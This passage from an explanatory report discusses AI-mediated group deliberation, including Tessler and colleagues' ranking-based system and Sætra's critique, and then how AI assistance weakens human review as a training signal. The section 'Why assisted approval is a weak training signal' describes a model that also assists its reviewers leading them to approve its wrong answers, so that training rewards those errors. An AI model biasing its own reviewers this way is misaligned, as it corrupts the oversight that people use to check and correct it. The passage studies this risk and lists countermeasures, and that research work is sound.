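5. The members rank the drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
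6. The system revises the statement in light of the critiques, and the members vote again.

In step 4, the software uses the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes. If one draft beats every other draft in head-to-head comparisons, that draft wins. Suppose draft A supports voting at 16, draft B supports a trial in local elections, and draft C supports keeping the age at 18 but teaching more politics at school. The second model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

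| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | A | B | C |
| Cara | B | C | A |
| Dev and Eve | C | B | A |

Three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins even though only Cara ranks it first. But if the model had misread Cara's opinion and swapped her first two choices, C would have beaten both others by three votes to two. The fairness of the count therefore depends on the model predicting each person's view accurately, which may be harder for people who express themselves less clearly or in non-standard English.

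Tessler and colleagues trained the system with 2,110 people in the United Kingdom and tested it with groups of up to five. Participants endorsed its statements more strongly than those of human mediators, and it wrote them in seconds rather than minutes. Revised statements won more approval than the first versions, and groups were less divided afterwards. Most of the system's advantage came from predicting the rankings and counting them rather than drafting. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more weight. The main findings also appeared in a demographically representative British sample.

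Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this isn't deliberation. In his view, people deliberate by facing one another, and they come to understand each other's values through the friction that the machine removes. The experiments measured support for a text, not whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe a machine is neutral.

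Tessler and colleagues have since accepted that people may lose trust and empathy when they are separated. They reply that people may speak more honestly when nobody is judging them, and that it is an open empirical question whether people need personal contact to produce a good proposal or to keep accepting it. A digital process could also include many people whom a face-to-face meeting would leave out. In surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their minds. They often reported learning about others' views.

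These replies are reasonable if the machine's task is to draft a proposal for people to discuss further. They don't show that the group reached a better-informed judgment, because the original system was designed to combine opinions fairly and did not check the claims behind them. Five people who share a mistaken belief about young voters could all endorse a statement based on it.

Others have tried to encourage tools that help people reason and coordinate. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and developers $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work, from 14 July to 3 October. The foundation feared that leaders would misunderstand fast-moving developments in AI or fail to act together. It asked fellows to draw up plans, build prototypes and present them to possible funders, and hoped some projects would become new organisations.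 The announced plan included no test of whether the tools improved anyone's judgment, so it adds no experimental evidence.

### Why assisted approval is a weak training signal

Over-reliance matters even more when a developer uses people's approval to train a model. Suppose the model earns a reward whenever a reviewer approves its answer, and 80 of every 100 answers are right. The following figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Shi and colleagues found:

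| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approves right answers | 90% | 98% |
| Approves wrong answers | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions per 100 answers | 84 | 86 |
| Difference in approval between right and wrong answers | 50 points | 38 points |

The assistant makes the reviewer more accurate overall, because most answers are right and the reviewer now approves more of them. But it also makes the reward worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reviewer approves a wrong answer 60% of the time with the assistant, up from 40% without it, so training discourages wrong answers less.

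Training can then make the problem worse. If the assistant rates certain kinds of wrong answer as correct and this makes reviewers more confident in them, the model being trained will produce more answers of that kind. This is especially likely when the same model writes the answers and assists the reviewer, because it has the same blind spots in both roles. Mistakes caused by an assistant tend to lean in the same direction, so they are less likely to cancel out over thousands of ratings than reviewers' random mistakes.

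McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce such consistent biases. They assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better-trained models, because it would have been too expensive to test this by training models with and without the critics. Their results therefore show that critics help people find bugs, but not that critics improve the models trained on those people's ratings.

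Stuhlmüller's "weird loop" has the same weakness, and process supervision doesn't remove it when the assistant also helps people judge the steps.

Developers can reduce the risk by planting known errors and measuring how many of them assisted reviewers catch. They can also show reviewers evidence before any verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, or ask other people to judge a sample of the answers without help. The last check works only where unassisted people can judge the answers reliably, and developers wanted an assistant because people can't do that on the hardest questions.

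### After the help is withdrawn

People who work with an assistant may learn from its evidence, or they may stop practising the skill they need to check it. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing these people without the assistant and comparing their scores with those of people who worked alone over the same period. Suppose both groups start at 70%. A month later, the group that used the assistant scores 72% without it, while the group that worked alone scores 80%. Relying on the assistant has then reduced people's improvement by eight percentage points.

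The meta-analyses don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, a limitation Vaccaro and colleagues note for their own 2026 averages. Most experiments measure performance while the assistant is present, so even a large benefit could be followed by a loss of skill.

Many experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. It found tentative evidence of higher synergy in the studies that did tell them. Without this feedback, people can hardly learn to recognise the model's wrong suggestions. The meta-analysis's averages could therefore understate synergy in workplaces where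 people soon see the results of their decisions, though many important decisions provide no quick feedback.

With practice, the fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind became more accurate when they worked without help. This shows that skills can grow in a group where many people sometimes use an AI assistant. But the group included people who had practised with different kinds of help and people who had practised alone, so its average could have risen even if those who had relied most on the AI's verdicts became less accurate.
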